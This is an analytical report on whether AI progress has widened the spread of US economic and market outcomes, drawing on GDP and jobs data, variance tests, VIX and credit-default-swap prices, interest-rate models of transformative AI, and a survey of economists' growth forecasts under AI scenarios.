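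The pandemic was a much larger outlier. In DBnomics' *Gross domestic product*, US quarterly growth from 1947 to 2025 has a standard deviation of 4.5 points and ranges from −28% in the second quarter of 2020 to 34.9% in the third. Those two quarters, out of 315, account for about 31% of the variance, and without them the standard deviation would be about 3.8 points. Including 2020 in the baseline therefore makes almost any later period look calm.

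### Railways, electricity and the internet

US railway building helped cause the financial panics of 1873 and 1893, and growth was extremely volatile in the decades around them. But the country also depended heavily on harvests and had no central bank until 1913. The economist Christina Romer has also argued that the way researchers constructed the early data makes the economy look more volatile than it was.

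Electricity spread through American factories mainly in the 1910s and 1920s. When Gadea and colleagues allowed for a change in 1917, they estimated that the variance of growth within expansions and recessions was 5.5 from 1917 to 1946, up from 3.8 before. We would expect this increase if electrification had made growth less predictable, but the later period also includes the end of the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. The estimates are also imprecise, and Gadea and colleagues found no change in 1917 with one of their three methods.

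The internet boom fell within the Great Moderation. According to Conversable Economist, the expansion before the 2001 recession lasted 120 months, compared with an average of 58 since the Second World War. Share prices were far less stable than the economy, and their volatility peaked in 2002 in Pástor and Veronesi's data.

These cases give little evidence that a new general technology makes total output more volatile. Volatility has clearly changed twice since 1875, falling both times, and computers were spreading during the more recent decline. Some economists credit part of that decline to better control of inventories and supply chains, which suggests that a new technology can also steady an economy. But three booms are too few to establish a rule, and none involved a technology that could help improve itself.

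### Growth, jobs and productivity since 2023

US GDP growth has averaged 2.7% since the start of 2023, with quarterly rates ranging from −0.6% to 4.7% in the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026). The weak quarters had little to do with AI. In the first quarter of 2025, when GDP shrank, imports grew at an annual rate of 38% as companies stocked up ahead of new tariffs. Imports fell at a 29% rate the next quarter, and growth rebounded to 3.8%. In the fourth quarter, a government shutdown took about 1 percentage point off growth, leaving it at 0.5% according to FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product*.

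Growth then picked up, to 2.5% in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.2% in the second, according to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026). BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts third-quarter growth at 4.3%, which is high but within the range of the previous three years.

Measurement error is large compared with these movements. BEA first put third-quarter growth at 3.4% and raised it by 0.9 points a month later. Economists had expected 3.1%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), so their forecast was off by 0.3 points at the first release and by 1.2 points after the revision.

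Growth in the sum of consumer spending and private fixed investment, which BEA also publishes, has moved outside its recent range. This sum leaves out trade, government and inventories, so it tends to be steadier than GDP. From 2023 to 2025 it grew at an average rate of 2.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. In the second and third quarters of 2026 it grew by 4.6% and 5.8%, and the third-quarter figure is more than 3.5 standard deviations above the earlier average. Michael Pearce of the consultancy Oxford Economics, quoted by RTTNews, attributes the strong third quarter partly to a "rampant AI boom". Two high quarters in a row look more like a rise in the expected value than like wider scatter, but two quarters are too few to be sure.

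Employment shows a clearer change of level. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) gives these averages for monthly job growth:

| Period | Average monthly job growth |
|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | 491,000 |
| 2023–2024 | 166,000 |
| 2025 | 9,700 |
| January to November 2026 | 70,000 |

Forecasting 2025 job growth from the pace of 2023 and 2024 would have produced a large error, but AI is not the obvious reason. Immigration restrictions and retirements have reduced the number of people looking for work, so some economists think unemployment could hold steady with almost no job growth. The monthly figures also still surprise economists. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and the Labor Department subtracted 78,000 jobs from its figures for the two previous months.

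Unemployment has moved much less. It was 4.6% in November 2025, according to CBS News' *Employers added 64,000 jobs in November, but unemployment rate jumps*, and 4.0% a year later. In 2020 it rose from below 4% to above 14% in two months.

Economists expect AI's effects to appear eventually in productivity, or output per hour worked. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports average growth of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. The trend seems to have changed, but the faster period began three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of it. Quarterly rates vary widely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025 in *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2025, Preliminary* (2026) and 1.4% for the second quarter of 2026 in *Productivity and Costs, Second Quarter 2026, Preliminary* (2026),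 and later raised the second figure to 2.1%. Most of this variation cancels out within a year. Growth over a full year was 1.9% and 2.2% in those two releases and 2.1% in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026).

### War, oil and tariffs

Even if volatility had risen, AI would have been only one of many possible explanations. The war on Iran, which began at the end of February 2026, disrupted energy supplies. Daily Sabah's *US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates* (2026) reports that drivers were paying 42% more for petrol by October, that tariffs had upended trade, and that the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates in September for the first time in three years. Consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 5.0% in the second quarter of 2026 and 2.1% in the third, according to RTTNews. Someone who didn't know about the war might mistake that swing for a sign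 that the economy had become unstable.

Stock and Watson credited the Great Moderation to the absence of shocks such as a war that cuts oil supplies. The war and tariffs should have made growth more volatile, yet it stayed steady. One possible explanation is that AI investment held growth up while these shocks pulled it down. In that case AI would have reduced the measured scatter by coincidence, and growth could become more volatile if the investment stopped.

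### Uncertainty after removing what was predictable

The standard deviation of growth treats every movement as a surprise, including those that forecasters saw coming. The economists Kyle Jurado, Sydney Ludvigson and Serena Ng built an index that avoids this. They take a large number of economic series, such as production, employment and prices, and forecast each with a statistical model that draws on many predictors. They then estimate how large the error in each forecast is likely to be, given how volatile recent errors have been. For one series, with y as its value h months from now and ŷ as the best forecast available today, uncertainty is

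U(h) = √E((y − ŷ)²)

The index is the average of U(h) across the series. Rapid change that the model predicts does not raise the index, so it separates the speed of change from its unpredictability better than raw volatility does. Jurado and colleagues scale each series to a standard deviation of 1 over the full sample, so a reading of 0.85 means the typical forecast error is about 85% of a series' standard deviation.

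Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng's *JLN 1-Year Ahead Macroeconomic Uncertainty* was 0.853 in December 2025, slightly below August's 0.856. *JLN 1-Month Ahead Macroeconomic Uncertainty* fell from 0.662 in March 2025 to 0.629 in June, and Ludvigson's *Uncertainty Data* reports a further 4.4% fall in macroeconomic uncertainty between June and December. A related index, Ludvigson, Ma and Ng's *LMN 3 Month Ahead Real Uncertainty*, covers only real activity, such as output and jobs, and includes data from during the war. It was 0.719 in February 2026 and 0.715 in June.

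Analysts and journalists wrote much more about uncertainty in 2025, while the expected errors calculated from statistical models fell slightly. The *World Uncertainty Index* of Ahir, Bloom and Furceri measures how often "uncertainty" and related words appear in the Economist Intelligence Unit's country reports. It more than doubled between the first and third quarters of 2025, from about 48,000 to 107,000, and was still at 82,000 in early 2026. The *Global Economic Policy Uncertainty Index* of Baker, Bloom and Davis, which is based on newspaper articles, rose from 351 in February 2026 to a peak of 446 in March, the first full month of the war, then fell to 278 by June.

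The Jurado index is the better evidence on outcome variance, but it has limits. Its estimates depend on past errors, so they can't reflect a break that has not yet caused errors. Ludvigson also removes the spikes caused by COVID-19, which makes the index a measure of uncertainty in more ordinary times. And its longest horizon is one year, whereas uncertainty about the growth rate has most of its effect on outcomes after that.

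### Series that have left their old range

Some series more closely tied to AI have grown much faster than GDP. By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027, according to its program committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). The conference's public list for 2027 shows 1,665 submissions.

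Random variation can't explain jumps of this size. If papers arrived independently at an average of 800 a year, the typical deviation would be √800, or about 28. The 2027 figure is 865 above the old average, so the average must have risen, even though the new rules limit each author to five submissions, which should, if anything, reduce the number.

One figure after the jump isn't enough to estimate how much the series will vary around its new level. The jump has still made forecasting harder, because nobody knows whether submissions will stay near 1,700, double again or fall. In the variance formula for a trend, uncertainty about the slope has increased, while the size of the yearly shocks remains unknown.

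Both counts also depend partly on how much effort goes into writing papers and finding vulnerabilities. STOC's committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, so twice as many papers need not mean twice as many discoveries. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the surge in recorded vulnerabilities, many of which may have existed unnoticed for years. If AI is mainly finding old flaws, the number could fall again once those have been recorded. Clubic reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so twice as many flaws still means about twice as many attacks to prepare for.

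Anthropic's revenue has grown very quickly, but at an uneven rate. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) gives revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth was about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, and average growth of 84% a quarter over the two quarters up to then. Extending the second quarter's growth rate would have produced a forecast of $28 billion for the third quarter, 66% too high.

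Movements this large have little effect on GDP while the sector is small. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, or about 0.2% of a US economy worth more than $30 trillion. Even if all of it counted as US output, an error of 50% would equal only 0.1% of GDP. The effect grows with the sector's share of GDP, and investment in data centres is already a larger share than Anthropic's revenue.

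These three series are also unrepresentative, because people noticed them for their jumps. Among thousands of recorded series, some will always leave their old range. These three show that AI has made certain quantities much harder to forecast, but not that this is true of the typical quantity.

### Testing for a change in variance

Suppose that s² is the variance of n recent observations and σ₀² the variance in the baseline period. If nothing has changed, and the data are independent and follow a bell curve, then

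(n − 1) · s² / σ₀²

follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, whose average is n − 1. For the 15 quarters since the start of 2023, with the 1984–2014 baseline of 2.4 points, the statistic is 14 × 2.33 / 5.76, or 5.7. It would have to exceed 23.7 to show a rise in variance at the 5% level.

Researchers have to choose the starting date before they look at the data, because a search for the most volatile period will always find one. If they don't know the date, they can use a method that accounts for having searched for it. One method in Gadea and colleagues' study adds up the squared deviations over time. If variance is constant, the running total rises in a nearly straight line, and a bend indicates a change in variance.

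Such methods need many observations on both sides of a break. Another method in the study requires each period to contain at least 15% of the sample, or about 82 quarters. With the same minimum, it could not detect a break in 2023 until the 2040s.

Even the simpler test, with a known date and baseline, has little power over a few years. The standard error of the logarithm of the sample variance is approximately

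√(2 / (n − 1))

With 12 quarters it is 0.43. A doubling of the variance raises the logarithm by 0.69, which is only 1.6 standard errors. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs 1.645, so it would miss a true doubling about half the time. To detect a variance that has risen by a factor r with a probability of 80%, the number of quarters must be about

n = 1 + 2 · ((1.645 + 0.842) / ln r)²

| Rise in variance | Rise in standard deviation | Quarters needed |
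|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | 76 |
| Doubling | 41% | 27 |
| Tripling | 73% | 12 |
| Quadrupling | 100% | 8 |

If the variance of growth had doubled at the start of 2023, economists could not reliably detect it until the third quarter of 2029.

Real growth figures make the task harder because they have fatter tails than a bell curve. Kurtosis, κ, a measure of how fat the tails are, was 6.9 for US growth from 1984 to 2014, compared with 3 for a bell curve. The standard error is then roughly √((κ − 1)/n), and detecting a doubling takes about 76 quarters, or 19 years.

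Growth since 2023 has been calm enough to be informative, even though finding no rise with such a low-powered test would normally tell us almost nothing. If the variance had doubled from the stricter baseline of 1.9 points, which covers variation within expansions and recessions, the chance of 15 quarters this calm would be only about 1%, assuming independent, normally distributed data. It is therefore unlikely that the ordinary quarterly variation of US GDP has risen by a large amount so far.

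The same calculation provides very little evidence about rare disasters. If AI had added a 2% yearly risk of a severe economic shock starting in 2023, the chance of seeing none by September 2026 would still have been 93%.

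## What market prices say about the expected spread

Macroeconomic uncertainty indices estimate the size of future forecast errors from past ones. Financial markets offer a more direct measure, because some contracts are worth more when traders expect larger movements.

The main contract of this kind is the option. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share on a later date at a fixed price, called the strike. A put option gives the right to sell at the strike. Suppose that a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $90 or $110 in a month, with equal probability. A call with a strike of $100 will pay $10 or nothing, so it is worth $5 on average. Doubling the spread, so that the two possible prices are $80 and $120, leaves the expected share price at $100 but doubles the value of the call to $10.

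Traders also run this calculation backwards, from an option's market price to its implied volatility, the volatility that would produce that price. For an option whose strike equals the current share price, a common approximation is

option price ≈ 0.4 · S · σ · √T

where S is the share price, σ the volatility per year and T the time to expiry in years. If a one-month option on a $100 share costs $2.30, the implied volatility is about 20%.

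### How the VIX is built

The best-known measure of implied volatility is the VIX, which the exchange operator Cboe calculates from options on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. Cboe's *VIX fact sheet* (2025) explains that only options with between 23 and 37 days to expiry count, so the VIX covers roughly the next month. Since a redesign in 2003, according to Cboe's *Volatility Index Methodology*, it has combined puts and calls over a wide range of strikes. Options Analysis Suite's *What Is VIX?* gives the formula:

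σ² = (2/T) · Σ (ΔKᵢ / Kᵢ²) · e^(rT) · Q(Kᵢ) − (1/T) · (F/K₀ − 1)²

Option i has strike Kᵢ and price Q(Kᵢ), and ΔKᵢ is the gap between neighbouring strikes. The interest rate is r, F is the index level that traders can lock in today for the expiry date, and K₀ is the strike at or just below F. The VIX is 100 times σ.

The sum includes puts with strikes below the current index level and calls with strikes above it. Dividing by the squared strike makes the combined value of these options depend on how far the index moves, in percentage terms, in either direction. The last term is a small correction for the gap between F and the nearest strike.

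The VIX is an annual rate, so dividing it by √12 gives a standard deviation for one month. A VIX of 20 corresponds to about 5.8%.

### The premium for bearing risk

A put on the S&P 500 pays out in a crash, when most investors are losing money elsewhere. They will pay more for it than its average payout, just as homeowners do for fire insurance. The VIX therefore overstates the spread that traders expect:

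VIX² = expected variance + risk premium

Suppose the VIX is 20 and traders expect volatility of 17%. The implied variance is 20² = 400 and the expected variance is 17² = 289, so the remaining 111, more than a quarter of the implied variance, is premium. If investors became nervous enough to pay double the premium, the VIX would rise to 22.6 with no change in the expected spread.

The mechanics of trading can move the VIX too. Cboe's *VIX Decomposition* (2025) splits the index's movements into six components, including the premium from supply and demand for options. On October 16, 2026, the VIX jumped about six points during the day, to above 22, which was more than the fall in the S&P 500 would have suggested, according to *KI-Werte wie CoreWeave-Aktie & Co. im Blick* (2026). When the VIX rises, banks that have sold options on it must buy VIX futures to limit their losses, and this pushes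 the VIX up further. Bank of America estimated that a sudden ten-point rise in the VIX futures closest to expiry could force banks to buy about 90% of a normal day's trading volume.

Despite the premium, the VIX can underestimate how much prices will move. The weekly changes reported in NDTV Profit's *86% To 30%* imply that it was about 19.4 at the end of October, which corresponds to an average daily move of 1% up or down. The S&P 500 then moved by an average of 1.6% a day in the first half of November, according to HeadTopics' *Chip Rout Drags US Stocks Lower*.

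### Calm index, restless shares

For most of 2026 the VIX was low while individual shares moved a lot. *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents*, from the Bank for International Settlements, reported that index volatility had risen early in the year but that the volatility of individual shares had risen much more. Xu (2026), in *Week of 6/1/2026* for Cboe, reported that the average implied volatility of individual shares was 45% by the start of June, near a one-year high. The VIX was only 15.8, and the gap of 29 points was a record.

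The index was calm until mid-October, going 53 trading days without a 1% fall, its longest such run since January 2020. The VIX was at about 16 just before it jumped on October 16, below the long-term median of 17.6 that Ahmed gives in *Buy the stock dip?*. Shares in companies that run AI data centres swung widely in the same weeks. According to Cabot Wealth's *What the Bond Market Is Telling Us About Leading AI Stocks*, Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 12.6% on October 29, its worst day ever, after reporting that it had spent more cash than it took in.

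The calm ended in November. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, on November 12. By November 20 the S&P 500 was 10% below its peak (Nazareth, 2026, *S&P 500 falls 10% from record, entering correction as AI trade unravels*). Huang returned three days later, and the index rose 4.7% in a day. The table shows the VIX over this period. Its last figure comes from *VIX volatility index fell from 40 to below 19 in six sessions* (UA.News).

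| Date in 2026 | VIX | Implied standard deviation over one month |
|---|---|---|
| Start of June | 15.8 | 4.6% |
| November 6, close | 25.6 | 7.4% |
| November 13, close | 19.3 | 5.6% |
| November 20, high | 40 | 11.5% |
| November 20, close | 35.9 | 10.4% |
| November 27, close | 25.1 | 7.3% |
| December 2, morning | Below 19 | Below 5.5% |

Traders expected the turmoil to pass. Ahmed reports that on November 25, VIX futures for the coming weeks cost more than those for later months, which happens when investors worry more about the immediate future. Over the past decade, such episodes have typically lasted about four trading sessions. By early December the VIX was only slightly above its long-term median, so option prices did not suggest that the next month would be unusually hard to predict.

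Technology shares have moved more than the market as a whole. Cboe applies the VIX method to the Nasdaq-100, an index weighted heavily toward technology, and publishes the result as the VXN. In the first half of November, the Nasdaq-100 moved by an average of 2.4% a day, 1.5 times as much as the S&P 500.

### Why the index can be calm when its members are not

For an index with hundreds of members, the earlier formula for the variance of an average of many firms reduces to

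index variance ≈ average correlation × average stock variance

If each share has a volatility of 40% and the average correlation between shares is 0.15, the index variance is 0.15 × 0.40² = 0.024, and its square root gives an index volatility of 15.5%. If the correlation rises to 0.5, index volatility rises to 28.3%, even though no single share has become more volatile.

| Average stock volatility | Average correlation | Index volatility |
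|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.15 | 15.5% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 28.3% |
| 60% | 0.15 | 23.2% |
| 60% | 0.5 | 42.4% |

The correlation in June works out to (15.8/45)², or about 0.12. Xu also attributes the record gap to historically low correlation. If the correlation had stayed at 0.12, the average share would have needed an implied volatility of 102% for the VIX to close at 35.9, as it did on November 20. It is much more likely that investors had begun to expect shares to fall together.

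The approximation treats all members of the index as equally large. In fact, a few technology companies have large weights, so one of them can move the index even if correlation doesn't rise. Nvidia lost about $1.4 trillion in market value between November 6 and its low point after Huang's resignation.

### Does AI only move profits between firms?

The index may have stayed calm because AI has so far moved profits between firms more than it has changed their total. If an AI product lets one company take $1 billion of yearly profit from a rival, both share prices move, but their combined value may not change. This explanation fits the steady growth of US GDP and Xu's account, in which company-specific news, including news about AI, was moving shares in different directions. If so, large movements in single shares are evidence that it is hard to pick the winners, but they are very little evidence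 about the economy as a whole.

The opposing explanation is that popular trades hold the VIX down. In a dispersion trade, an investor sells options on the index and buys options on its members, and profits if the shares move a lot but offset one another. This lowers the VIX and raises the implied volatility of single shares, so the gap can widen without any change in what people expect. Bartholomew (2026) reported in *Dispersion trades weather AI selloff, for now* that some versions gained almost 7% as single-stock volatility surged. Speculators added to the demand for options on single shares. In June, Xu found that buyers mostly wanted calls, and that the ratio of puts to calls was at its lowest outside the "meme stock" craze of 2021 and the technology bubble of the late 1990s.

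Actual movements in the index help separate the two explanations. Cheap options can't account for 53 trading days without a 1% fall, so at least part of the calm was real. But option trading can also affect share prices. Banks that buy index options from volatility sellers often protect themselves by buying shares after a fall and selling them after a rise, which makes the index steadier.

The November sell-off is evidence against the idea that AI's gains and losses reliably cancel out. News about the head of one company moved the whole index. On November 17, volatility rose more sharply in the S&P 500 than in the Nasdaq-100, and an investment manager quoted in UA.News' *Wall Street fear index reaches 27.7 points* said the market was pricing in stress for large companies in general. This pattern is consistent with the shift from firm-specific to economy-wide risk in Pástor and Veronesi's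 model.

Investors were also worried about risks other than AI that affect most companies at once: the war with Iran, inflation and higher interest rates. Inflation had already made shares and bonds move together in June, when Xu found that they were doing so more closely than at any time since 1962. An investor who held both for safety was less protected than usual, although the VIX was near its low for the year.

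### The price of insurance against default

Credit default swaps cover longer periods than the VIX, most often five years. A swap insures a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. Traders quote the premium in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The premium for Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, reached a record 385 basis points on December 4, up from 144 in January, according to *KI auf Pump* (2026). At that rate, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt cost about $385,000 a year.

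The premium implies a probability of default. If creditors would recover a share R of their money, then

yearly default rate ≈ premium / (1 − R)

Under the usual assumption that R is 40%, Oracle's implied default rate is 3.85% / 0.6, or 6.4% a year, which gives about a 27% chance of default over five years. *KI auf Pump* does the same calculation for other companies and warns that the results are not forecasts, because the premium includes a reward for bearing risk and is distorted by hedging. The January figure in the table uses the same method.

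| Company and date | Premium, basis points | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, January 2026 | 144 | 11% |
| Oracle, December 4 | 385 | 27% |
| SpaceX, November 5 | 287 | 21% |
| Meta, October | 108 | 9% |
| Nvidia, October | 101 | 8% |

These premiums reflect the risk of very bad outcomes, which can grow without any increase in the spread. Suppose a company owes $60 billion, and its assets in five years have an expected value of $100 billion with a standard deviation of $20 billion. It defaults if the assets fall more than two standard deviations below the expected value, which has a probability of about 2%. That probability rises to 16% if either the expected value drops to $80 billion or the standard deviation doubles. Oracle's share price halved between January and early December, so at least part of the rise in its premium probably comes from a lower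 expected value.

The sector-wide rise is more informative about shared risk. By about the start of November, the cost of insuring Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had reached its highest level in data going back to 2021. Hindustan Times' *AI Investors Are Racing to Get Insurance on the Biggest Market Bet* quotes Eugene Grinberg of the data provider Solve, who took the lack of exceptions as a sign of concern about the sector rather than particular companies.

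Links between these companies explain some of this. Oracle's five-year CDS hit its latest record after a report that OpenAI had missed an internal revenue target by nearly 20%, according to CNA's *Oracle's five-year CDS widens to new peak, bond yield hits record high*. OpenAI's contract makes up about 45% of Oracle's order backlog, so OpenAI's disappointing results raised the risk that Oracle would default. Even so, the implied chance of default over five years was below 10% for both Meta and Nvidia, so the market was far from forecasting a general collapse.

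### What interest rates can reveal

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term interest rates should be high if AI were about to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In either case, lenders become scarce, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) has to rise.

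In a standard model, the real yearly rate on a loan of h years is approximately

r = ρ + p + γ · g − ½ · γ² · (σ² + h · Var(g))

Here ρ measures impatience, and p is the yearly probability of an event after which savings no longer matter. The expected growth rate of consumption is g, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer. The last term reflects uncertainty from yearly shocks (σ²) and from doubt about the growth rate (Var(g)). When the future is uncertain, people save more as a precaution, which lowers the interest rate.

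With γ = 2, each extra point of expected growth raises the real rate by 2 points. If investors were certain of growth of 30% a year, which is how Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well, real rates would be above 50%. But greater uncertainty about growth lowers rates. Raising the standard deviation of growth from 0.5 to 2 points lowers the ten-year rate by 0.75 points and the 30-year rate by 2.25 points. An ordinary long-term rate is therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but it gives little reason to think they expect a narrow spread.

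Small probabilities of an extreme event are also hard to detect in interest rates. A 10% chance over ten years that savings will stop mattering raises the yearly interest rate by only about 1 percentage point. Ordinary news moved the two-year US Treasury yield by more than a quarter of a percentage point in the first half of November 2026.

Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada to test the link between growth and interest rates. Higher real rates were followed by higher GDP growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. Because long overlapping periods from four similar countries provide few independent observations, they also calculated real rates using inflation forecasts from 89 countries and found similar results. In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low and concluded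 that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

They prefer interest rates to share prices because AI's effect on share prices is ambiguous. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and fear of extinction lowers share prices.

### Tests and objections

A more direct test is to measure how bonds respond to AI news. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, examined US Treasury yields around 15 release events for major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points, and the fall was still there 15 trading days later. Yields on inflation-linked and corporate bonds moved similarly.

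In the paper's model, this means an average release lowered the expected growth rate, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.13 points, or did some of both. Changes in uncertainty about growth do not appear to explain the result. This is the most direct market evidence on whether AI progress widens the expected spread, and it suggests the releases in those two years did not widen it.

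The evidence is limited to fifteen events, and other economic news could have arrived at the same time. Yields began to fall before the releases, which Andrews and Farboodi attribute partly to outside experts who had early access to the models. The conclusion about uncertainty also depends on treating all investors as one person with a particular attitude to risk. The test ends in 2024, before AI progress reached its present speed.

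Critics of the interest-rate argument question how people would respond to the prospect of transformative AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brought desirable new products, such as treatments for ageing, people might save more to afford them. Fear of extinction would not necessarily make people spend heavily either, because anyone who survived would still need savings.

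In a model by Maresca (2025), households compete for wealth partly because it would give them a strategic advantage once transformative AI arrives, so they accept lower returns from productive capital. Interest rates can still rise well before any breakthrough and diverge from the return on capital. An observer who looked at only one of the two could misjudge what people expect.

Ten-year Treasury yields of around 5% in November 2026 are not a clear sign that investors expect transformative AI. The yields include expected inflation, and market prices implied a 94% probability of a Federal Reserve rate increase in December, according to The Korea Times' *Wall Street slumps on AI jitters ahead of Nvidia results, Anthropic IPO* (2026). Borrowing by AI companies also raises rates, whether or not their investments succeed. *KI auf Pump* cites an estimate that companies close to AI had borrowed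 about $466 billion by mid-October, up from $101 billion in the same period of 2025.

### Outcomes that prices leave out

No standard contract isolates the spread of possible economic growth rates over the next three to five years. The VIX covers one month, and the most common default swaps cover five years. Some options run longer than the VIX, such as puts investors have bought that expire in 2028 and pay out if shares in the data-centre operator CoreWeave fall below $35. Bonds run for 30 years or more, but their yields combine expected growth, uncertainty and the risk of catastrophe in one number.

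Market prices also contain little information about outcomes in which a contract's payment would be worthless. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, extinction and unlimited abundance have the same effect on prices, because extra money is useless in both. The price of a risky asset relative to a safe one depends only on the futures in which neither has happened. If investors thought there was a 5% chance of either within a year, option prices would reflect only the spread of outcomes in the other 95%, so the VIX could be low even if investors seriously feared extinction.

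Market prices also don't reflect harms that do not reduce company profits. If AI replaced many workers and their wages became profits, share prices could rise steadily while millions of people lost their income. Deaths, lost privacy or a weaker democracy affect the S&P 500 only as far as they change its companies' earnings.

Traders are creating contracts on more specific outcomes. The trading firm Jump has begun to offer protection against a fall in the price of computing power, and the prediction market Kalshi lets people bet on which US states will halt new data centres before 2028. If contracts like these traded heavily, their prices could show how uncertain people are about AI itself, but so far there has been little trading in the data-centre bets.

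## Surveys that ask experts for whole distributions

Surveys can ask experts directly how widely economic growth might vary over the next three to five years, which market prices can't isolate. Some surveys collect several points on each expert's probability distribution, so researchers can measure each expert's uncertainty separately from the disagreement among experts and test whether rapid AI progress would increase either.

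### Sixty-nine economists and three scenarios

The most detailed survey of this kind on AI and the US economy comes from a team led by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Otto Kuusela of the Forecasting Research Institute. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with a verified record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Answering the questions took about eight hours on average. The team had contacted 4,866 experts, so the 121 in the final sample were unusually willing to take part. The team reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent to match the economists it had invited, and this changed the results little.

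The survey describes three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI handles almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and cuts years of research to months or days.

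A capability counts only if AI matches people on both cost and reliability. The scenarios don't specify how widely AI is adopted, so a respondent could expect rapid progress and still expect companies to make little use of AI.

Respondents gave each scenario a probability and forecast the economy under it. They also gave an "unconditional" forecast, which takes all the scenarios into account. They stated 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario, but only the 50th for the other two scenarios. The table shows economists' forecasts of average yearly growth from 2025 to 2029.

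| Case | Average probability | Median forecast of growth | Median 10th and 90th percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | Not asked |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | Not asked |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 1.2% and 5.5% |
| Unconditional | – | 2.5% | 1.0% and 4.0% |

The last column describes a typical economist and leaves out disagreement between economists. To include it, the team fitted a bell curve to each economist's three percentiles and averaged the curves. This gives a mixture distribution, which is equivalent to picking an economist at random and then drawing an outcome from that person's curve. Its 80% interval runs from 0.7% to 4.6% in the unconditional case and from 1.2% to 6.4% under rapid progress.

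Pooling is useful for studying disagreement, but it isn't the best way to make a forecast. If each economist's intervals were well calibrated, the pooled interval would be too wide, because it adds the differences between economists to ranges that were already wide enough.

The team also capped extreme answers so that a few people would not dominate the variance. It counted growth above 10% as 10%, and labour-force participation (the share of adults who have or seek a job) below 45% as 45%. The caps matter most in the rapid scenario, where the AI experts' pooled distribution reached the 10% growth cap at its 90th percentile and some of these experts forecast growth well above 10%.

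### Rapid progress doubles the variance of growth

Nobody stated percentiles for the slow and moderate scenarios, so the team combined the two and worked out the distribution that each person's other answers implied. Let m and v be the mean and variance of someone's unconditional forecast, m_R and v_R those under rapid progress, and p the probability of rapid progress. The mean and variance in the combined slow-or-moderate case are then

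m_S = (m − p · m_R) / (1 − p)

v_S = (v − p · v_R − p(1 − p)(m_R − m_S)²) / (1 − p)

An economist who gave the median answer to every question would assign a 10% chance to rapid progress. The 80% ranges in the table imply a standard deviation of 1.17 points unconditionally and 1.68 points under rapid progress. The formulas then give a mean of 2.4% and a standard deviation of 1.06 points for the slow-or-moderate case. This economist's variance would therefore be 2.5 times as large under rapid progress as under slow or moderate progress.

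Across the whole pool, the standard deviation of growth to 2030 is 1.98 points under rapid progress and 1.36 under slow or moderate progress, so the variance is 2.1 times as large under rapid progress. The next table shows the same comparison for other quantities.

| Economists' forecasts | Standard deviation in 2030, slow or moderate | Standard deviation in 2030, rapid | Ratio of variances, 2030 | Ratio of variances, 2050 |
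|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, five-year average | 1.36 points | 1.98 points | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Share of wealth held by the richest 10% | 3.4 points | 4.9 points | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Unemployment rate | 2.4 points | 3.0 points | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Labour-force participation | 3.8 points | 4.5 points | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Median household income | $10,538 | $10,747 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

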